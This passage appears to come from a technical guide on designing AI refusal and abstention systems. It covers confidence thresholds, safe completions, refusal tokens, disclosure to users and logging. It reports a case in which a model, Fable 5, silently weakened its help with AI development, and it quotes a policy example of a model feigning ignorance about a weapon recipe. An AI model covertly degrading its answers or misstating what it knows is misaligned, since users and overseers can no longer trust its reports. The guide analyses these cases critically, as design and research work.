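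| Confidence rule | 7,500 | 300 | 225 | 6,984 |
| Both | 7,152 | 286 | 22 or 23 | 6,844 |

Adding the confidence rule to the topic rule removes about 1,621 wrong answers and 763 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

The confidence rule does little to prevent misuse. It cuts the number of barred requests answered from 30 to 22 or 23, but most of the answers it withholds would have been wrong, and so useless to a misuser. The number answered correctly falls only from 24 to about 22. The topic check on the reply would do much more. If it caught 80% of the remaining barred requests, only four or five would get an answer. If it also wrongly blocked 0.5% of permitted replies, honest users would lose about 36 answers.

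Adding the topic rule to the confidence rule loses about 140 right answers and stops about 200 barred requests. The loss looks small relative to the benefit here because 3% of the questions are barred. If only one question in 10,000 were barred, the same rule would lose about 144 right answers and stop fewer than one barred request on average.

### What the user gets instead

With both rules on, the system leaves 2,848 of the 10,000 questions unanswered. Depending on which check failed, it can usually give a better response than a plain refusal, though a refusal is simplest.

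| Reason for stopping | What may help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Barred subject | General information, a fallback model, access through a verification programme | Asking what the answer is for, since a misuser can lie |
| Low confidence | A hedged answer, a web search, a human expert | A fallback to a weaker model, which will usually know less |
| Unclear question | A clarifying question | Sampling more answers |

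A partial answer can work even when the rule exists for legal reasons. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks whether to buy a company's shares. The model should decline to give direct financial advice, then offer analysts' reports and the arguments on each side. OpenAI counts it as a failure if the model only says that it isn't a licensed adviser. The budgeting app from the earlier example could also decline to give direct advice and then offer relevant information.

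#### Safe completions

OpenAI has developed partial answers most fully for dual-use requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance, one worded neutrally and the other sounding more suspicious. The older model o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse according to the user's apparent intent, fully answered the neutral request and refused the other. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the details even when the request was neutral. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

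OpenAI first trained the model on examples of direct answers, safe completions that give only general guidance, and refusals that suggest alternatives. During reinforcement learning, it scored each reply with:

score = helpfulness × safety

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. With invented values, four replies to a dual-use request might score as follows:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
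| Full dangerous detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A score that rewarded only safety would rate the flat refusal as highly as the overview. Multiplying the safety score by a usefulness score rewards the model for giving the most useful reply that stays within the policy. OpenAI also changed the policy's test from whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing to whether the reply would make the wrongdoing materially easier. For example, the model can now describe car thieves' methods in broad terms, but it should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to do harm.

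Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in training method, then tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Training on safe completions made replies to dual-use prompts safer. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests and stayed about the same on the rest. In a separate test, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

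GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may account for only part of the gap.

The largest gain in helpfulness, more than 1 point on a 4-point scale, was on malicious prompts. A flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety education scores 2, so a model can gain a point on these prompts without giving the user anything they asked for. A user might assemble a dangerous procedure from several answers that are each safe, so the topic check on the reply should cover the whole conversation.

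OpenAI extended this style to the Model Spec in September 2025. Researchers have since built tests for it, including *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which uses benign, dual-use and malicious versions of roughly the same task to measure whether a model adjusts how much help it gives. A designer could build similar sets for a barred subject.

#### Hedges, questions and people

For uncertain answers, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking leads to two confidence thresholds. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a confident wrong one −9 and abstaining 0, while hedging changes the first two scores to 0.8 and −3. Hedging beats abstaining when 0.8*p* − 3(1 − *p*) is above zero, which happens above about 79% confidence. A plain answer beats a hedged one only above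 about 97%. Without hedging, the system would abstain below 90% and answer plainly above it. With hedging, it gives hedged answers between about 79% and 97%, so it can help with more questions and warn users about some answers it would otherwise have given plainly.

A clarifying question suits requests like the one about *Casino Royale*. OpenAI weighs the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York and say so. But if a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the name on the label, because a wrong guess could hurt someone.

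Human experts can answer the questions that remain, but their time is limited. Reviewing the 2,384 drafts that the confidence rule withheld in the worked example would take about 200 hours at five minutes each, and about a third of the drafts would be right. Reviewing the 464 requests that the topic filter blocked would take about 39 hours and clear 194 of them. A designer with few reviewers could start with blocked requests that users appeal and with uncertain answers where a mistake would be serious.

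### Tuning each kind of refusal separately

Designers often can't adjust how readily a model trained to refuse does so. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) restores that control by adding a special token to the start of every reply in the training data. One token marks an ordinary answer, and the others each mark a kind of refusal. Before the model writes anything else, it assigns each of these tokens a probability. If the probability of the most likely refusal token meets the threshold set for it, the system inserts that token, which usually leads the model to refuse.

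Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on CoCoNot, with one token for each of its five categories of refusal. They then lowered the thresholds for the categories in the first two rows to 0.1. For comparison, they set the same threshold in a model with a single token for all refusals.

| Type of request | Refused, no thresholds | Refused, two thresholds at 0.1 | Refused, single token at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
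| Treats the model as a person | 85.2% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| Has no definite answer | 85.6% | 93.6% | 88.5% |
| Incomplete | 88.8% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| Unsafe | 99.2% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 85.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Should be answered | 11.6% | 11.9% | 22.8% |

The separate thresholds raised refusals mainly where the researchers wanted them and added almost no false refusals. In the single-token model, the lower threshold raised false refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same questions they tested on.

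The categories also overlap. When the researchers switched off the token for requests that treat the model as a person, the model still refused many of them under another category. A request for a stock recommendation, for example, could also count as unsafe or as needing information the model lacks.

The model's reply doesn't always match its token. In 75 of 1,371 cases, the model answered after a refusal token or refused after an answer token. Some of these replies began with a disclaimer and then answered, which can be reasonable. A designer should therefore record the reply as well as the token.

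In a small system, refusal tokens could replace the topic check on the request, and adjusting them takes no retraining. They are a poor substitute for the confidence check because CoCoNot's categories sort requests by kind, and a question about an obscure birthday looks like any other factual question.

### What to tell the user

Telling users why the system declined helps them decide what to do next, while a vague "I can't help with that" does not. A biologist who learns that a virology filter blocked the request can apply for verified access, and someone who learns that the model is unsure can look the answer up.

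OpenAI and Anthropic both expect their models to be open about declining, but they make different exceptions. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to apply hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user. For example, if a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't use miles, then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI also tells its models not to avoid a subject just because it is controversial, and treats "that's beyond my current scope" as a wrong response to a question about Tiananmen Square.

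The exceptions cover instructions that a developer has explicitly marked as confidential and some dangerous information. In OpenAI's example, a user lists chemicals and steps and asks whether the model knows of any use for the combination. If the combination would make a weapon, the model should say it isn't aware of any use. OpenAI reasons that a refusal can confirm a correct guess, because a user could try combinations one after another until the model refuses to answer instead of saying no. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare and generally prefers a refusal to a lie.

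If a system with a confidence rule feigns ignorance, users can no longer take "I'm not aware of any" as an honest report. Refusing every question about weapon recipes would also avoid revealing whether a user's guess is right. This favors a broad topic rule for such subjects, although it blocks more harmless questions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) governs the model's own behaviour and is separate from the rules for its classifiers. Under it, Claude may decline without giving its reasons but should be "transparent about the fact that it isn't helping" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Anthropic also forbids white lies and wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule (Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Claude should therefore say it won't discuss the chemicals rather than claim not to know about them.

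Models don't always follow these documents. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec overall 87% of the time, up from 72% for GPT-4o. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

#### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic departed from this openness when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It weakened the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic worried about speeding up developers who might not have adequate protections of their own. The system card described the safeguard, which altered the prompt, steered the model's activations or made small changes to its weights.

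Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* that Anthropic estimated the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The criticism was still fierce, and some came from people who usually support Anthropic's safety work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the safeguard strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the restriction could affect people who develop AI for cancer research.

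Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the biology and cybersecurity filters, which notified users when triggered, could be frustrating but were within Anthropic's rights. He objected to Anthropic concealing its limits on AI research, said he could no longer trust the model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier there too.

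*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the apology Anthropic issued two days after the launch, in which the company explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives, but it now called this "the wrong tradeoff". It replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the API received a reason for each refusal.

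Anthropic's first argument has some merit, because attackers do learn from each block. But concealment does more harm than the 0.03% figure suggests. An engineer who makes 100 requests loses one answer if the system openly refuses one, but has to check all 100 if it secretly weakens one. The system would also record a weakened answer as an ordinary error, so the measured selective risk would rise and nobody could tell how much of the increase came from the model's ignorance.

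Disclosure didn't settle whether Anthropic should restrict these requests at all. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing software. After the change, users could at least see the restriction, so they could argue about it or choose another model.

A designer can keep the details of a filter secret without hiding that it triggered. Telling the user the category and which model answered is usually enough. The exact score would help an attacker measure how close each new wording came to the threshold.

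### What to log and when to retune

For each request, the system should log both topic scores, the confidence score, the thresholds in force, which check (if any) stopped the request, and what the user received. It should also keep a sample of withheld drafts so reviewers can check how many were right. These records would make it harder for an operator to claim that the model was unsure when the subject was barred.

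The two topic checks can help improve each other. When the check on the reply stops a request that the first check let through, the first check probably missed it, and reviewers can add confirmed misses to the first classifier's training data. Reviewers won't see requests that get past both checks, so the designer still needs outside testers to find them.

Reviewers can tell from regular grading when the confidence threshold needs attention. In the worked example, reviewers who grade 200 answers a week should find about eight errors, a rate of 4%. Suppose they investigate whenever they find 14 or more. If the true error rate is still 4%, they will investigate needlessly in about 3% of weeks. If it has doubled to 8%, they will have about a 74% chance of noticing in any given week.

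The designer should recalibrate the confidence threshold after any change to the topic filter, the model or its prompt, without waiting for errors. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, the new filter let through many questions that a calibration set from July would have excluded. If each subject has its own threshold, the designer should recalibrate those too, starting with the subject whose boundary moved.

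A sudden change in the number of blocked requests is another reason to investigate, and sometimes to undo a recent update before investigating. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini that was meant only to improve the length of the model's replies. It withdrew that version less than a week later because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.
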